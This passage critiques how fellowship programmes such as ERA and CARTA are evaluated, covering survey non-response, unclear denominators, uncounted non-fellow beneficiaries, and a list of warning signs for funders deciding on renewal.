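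Another weakness of surveys done years later is that people stop replying. *Transformed through the CARTA experience* reports that 135 of 209 fellows answered a mid-term survey. In the three oldest cohorts 45% replied, against about 80% in the three newest. (The published table lists 27 replies from the 26 members of the seventh cohort, so at least one entry must be wrong.) So the fellows who could say most about lasting effects were the least likely to answer. If 80% of the 135 had said they were still doing research, the true share of all 209 could have been from 52% to 87%. Searching the web for the 74 who didn't reply would narrow that range in a day or two.

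ERA has much less information about careers than about events. In 2023 its staff guessed that roughly 80% of earlier fellows were doing relevant work, including community-building, and that about 60% were doing research directly. They based this on personal contact and a quick online search, and most of the alumni were still students who hadn't yet had to choose a career. It was a reasonable first guess, and ERA could now replace it with a proper count of the same people.

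Such a count would need a clear denominator. The evaluation refers to 24 researchers whom ERA brought together, while Trinity College counted 31 fellows that summer. Perhaps the other seven took part remotely. Four successes would be 17% of 24 but 13% of 31.

The scores also leave out people from the Global South who benefited without being fellows. ERA let some people from ILINA and Latin America's catastrophic-risk community join its opening workshops, and saw no loss of quality. Many of the events were online, so extra guests cost almost nothing. A funder could ask ERA to open more of its sessions to such guests, and ask them a year later whether they were still in touch with anyone they had met.

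Other programmes in the field publish less. The university groups that came out of Condor Camp South Africa would now be a good test of institutional results, and the test only requires finding out whether the groups still meet and whether their founders still run them.

Evaluators in other fields face the same limits. *Advancing Women's Global Health Leadership*, an evaluation of a fellowship for women in Kenya and South Africa, acknowledges that it relies mainly on self-reports from a small group of participants and has no long-term results. Participants did report that some mentors had little time for them, the kind of problem surveys detect well.

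### Warning signs

Most young programmes will show one or two of these signs, and a funder can help fix them. Four or five are a reason to talk to former fellows before renewing the grant.

- One funder pays nearly all the costs, and the organisers have no serious application in with another.
- Everything depends on one organiser. African health programmes have often owed their success to a strong director, so ask who would run the next cohort if that person left.
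- The report gives more figures for events each year, but none for where earlier fellows work.
- It names successful alumni without saying how many people took part.
- The host university is "exploring" whether it can take over a salary, and the grant ends in less than a year.
- Only the visiting partner's staff can run the model or open the data.
- Fellows praise the programme in public but wouldn't advise a friend to give up a job for it.
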